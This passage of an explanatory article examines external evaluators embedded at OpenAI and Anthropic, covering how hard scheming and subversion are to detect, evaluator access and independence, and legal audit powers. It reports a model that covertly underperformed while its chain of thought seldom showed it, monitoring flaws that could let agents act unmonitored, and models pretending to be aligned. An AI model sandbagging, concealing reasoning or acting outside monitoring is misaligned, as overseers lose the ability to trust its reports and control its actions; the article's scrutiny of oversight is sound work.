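Apollo worked with OpenAI on the research into whether models favour their scorers' wishes over those of the company's leaders, and it has tested training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. This experience makes Apollo well qualified for the pilot, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a company it has often worked with.

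The third claim is easy to refute and very hard to confirm. One clear attempt would disprove it. If Apollo found none, the strength of the evidence would depend on how much it had examined and how good it was at recognising an attempt. Let p be the share of sessions that contain one, d the chance that a reviewer recognises it, and n the number of sessions in a random sample. The chance of finding nothing is

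(1 − pd)ⁿ

If one session in 1,000 contained an attempt and reviewers recognised every one they saw, they would find none in a sample of 3,000 sessions only about 5% of the time. If they recognised just one attempt in ten, they would find none about 74% of the time. Finding none would then be weak evidence that there were no attempts among the millions of sessions the company might run.

So the fourth claim matters most. If the reasoning behind subversion is often undetectable, failing to find subversion during internal use is weak evidence that there was none. The tests behind the second claim are also weaker evidence when a model recognises them without writing that down. This is a real concern because Astra covertly underperformed, and its chain of thought seldom revealed it.

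Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and treats this right as essential. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence. It has agreed not to do either just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

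Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If the logs weren't available and OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that the company had refused an attestation and that this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the story. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep some true and important statements out of the report.

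### The first findings

The new agreements are too recent to have produced much, but earlier work inside the two companies gives some idea of what to expect.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, at least one of which could have let agents carry out many actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but the evaluators have not verified this.

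Two people found these flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that deep access helps evaluators. The findings also show why someone outside OpenAI should test its claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack a day in advance. They don't refute that claim, because the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

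The other early result is METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but METR's access was similarly deep. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's team examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

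Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times for the speed-up. METR calculated a higher figure, 1.9, from the company's own index of test results because it included newer models that nobody outside the company could use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

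In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which made the acceleration look more dramatic. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Other conclusions are almost impossible for readers to assess. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible obstacles. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing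 exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for hiding techniques, but it is less clear that it justifies hiding most of the evidence METR found most useful. Outside readers cannot judge how much of that evidence described techniques.

### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object that it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion,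 which could discourage employees from sharing anything embarrassing.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it is sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right. An evaluator with a clear question can learn a great deal from training records without reading office messages. But an evaluator who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong needs to explore more freely, and most of OpenAI's agreements don't allow that. METR's freedom to set priorities within one training run comes closest to allowing it.

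Another objection is that the companies choose who examines them, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. There is some evidence that METR can resist this pressure. In May it published an unfavourable review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026), and five months later it still received the deepest access. METR had found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic now lists financial and operational independence among its requirements for evaluators, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

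Goodfire's position is more awkward, because a firm that might sell itself or its tools to OpenAI isn't an ideal judge of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. Accounting firms have had a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and after Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

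Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, also has a conflict of interest. It discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its description of the access limits still agrees with Apollo's and Transluce's own accounts.

The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If METR's six people did nothing for 40 hours a week but read the 100,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flagged each week in August, at ten minutes each, they would get through

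6 × 40 × 6 = 1,440

or about 1.4%. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was far more positive and hoped that Anthropic's arrangement would become standard. Six people can still discover a serious problem, as the two at OpenAI did. Krell's concern is that a company will present their report as assurance about everything they had no time to examine. Evaluators can cover more with the help of AI agents, but the Hugging Face investigators found such agents unreliable, and checking their work takes time too.

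### Voluntary access and legal powers

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners get their authority from the law. A bank can't choose its examiners, restrict them to agreed questions or dismiss them for embarrassing findings. Anthropic and OpenAI granted access voluntarily, and the White House accord could not force them to continue it.

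The California and New York laws that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026 would not have filled this gap, because neither provided for independent verification. METR's team at Anthropic can see far more than those laws entitle state officials to see. Only the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would entitle officials to comparable access.

Governments can also sue, as California did in the week of OpenAI's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over relevant documents, including ones it would have redacted from an evaluator's report. But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, often takes years, and concerns whether the company broke the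 law. An evaluator already working inside the company can warn about a dangerous model while it is still in training.

A law requiring audits could give auditors both early access and the power to insist on it. Legislators could let a regulator appoint the auditors, have companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their own examiner, and let an official who has seen the evidence decide on disputed redactions. Qualified auditors could still be hard to find, because Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include being able to tell when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to be aligned, which the companies' own researchers can't yet do reliably.
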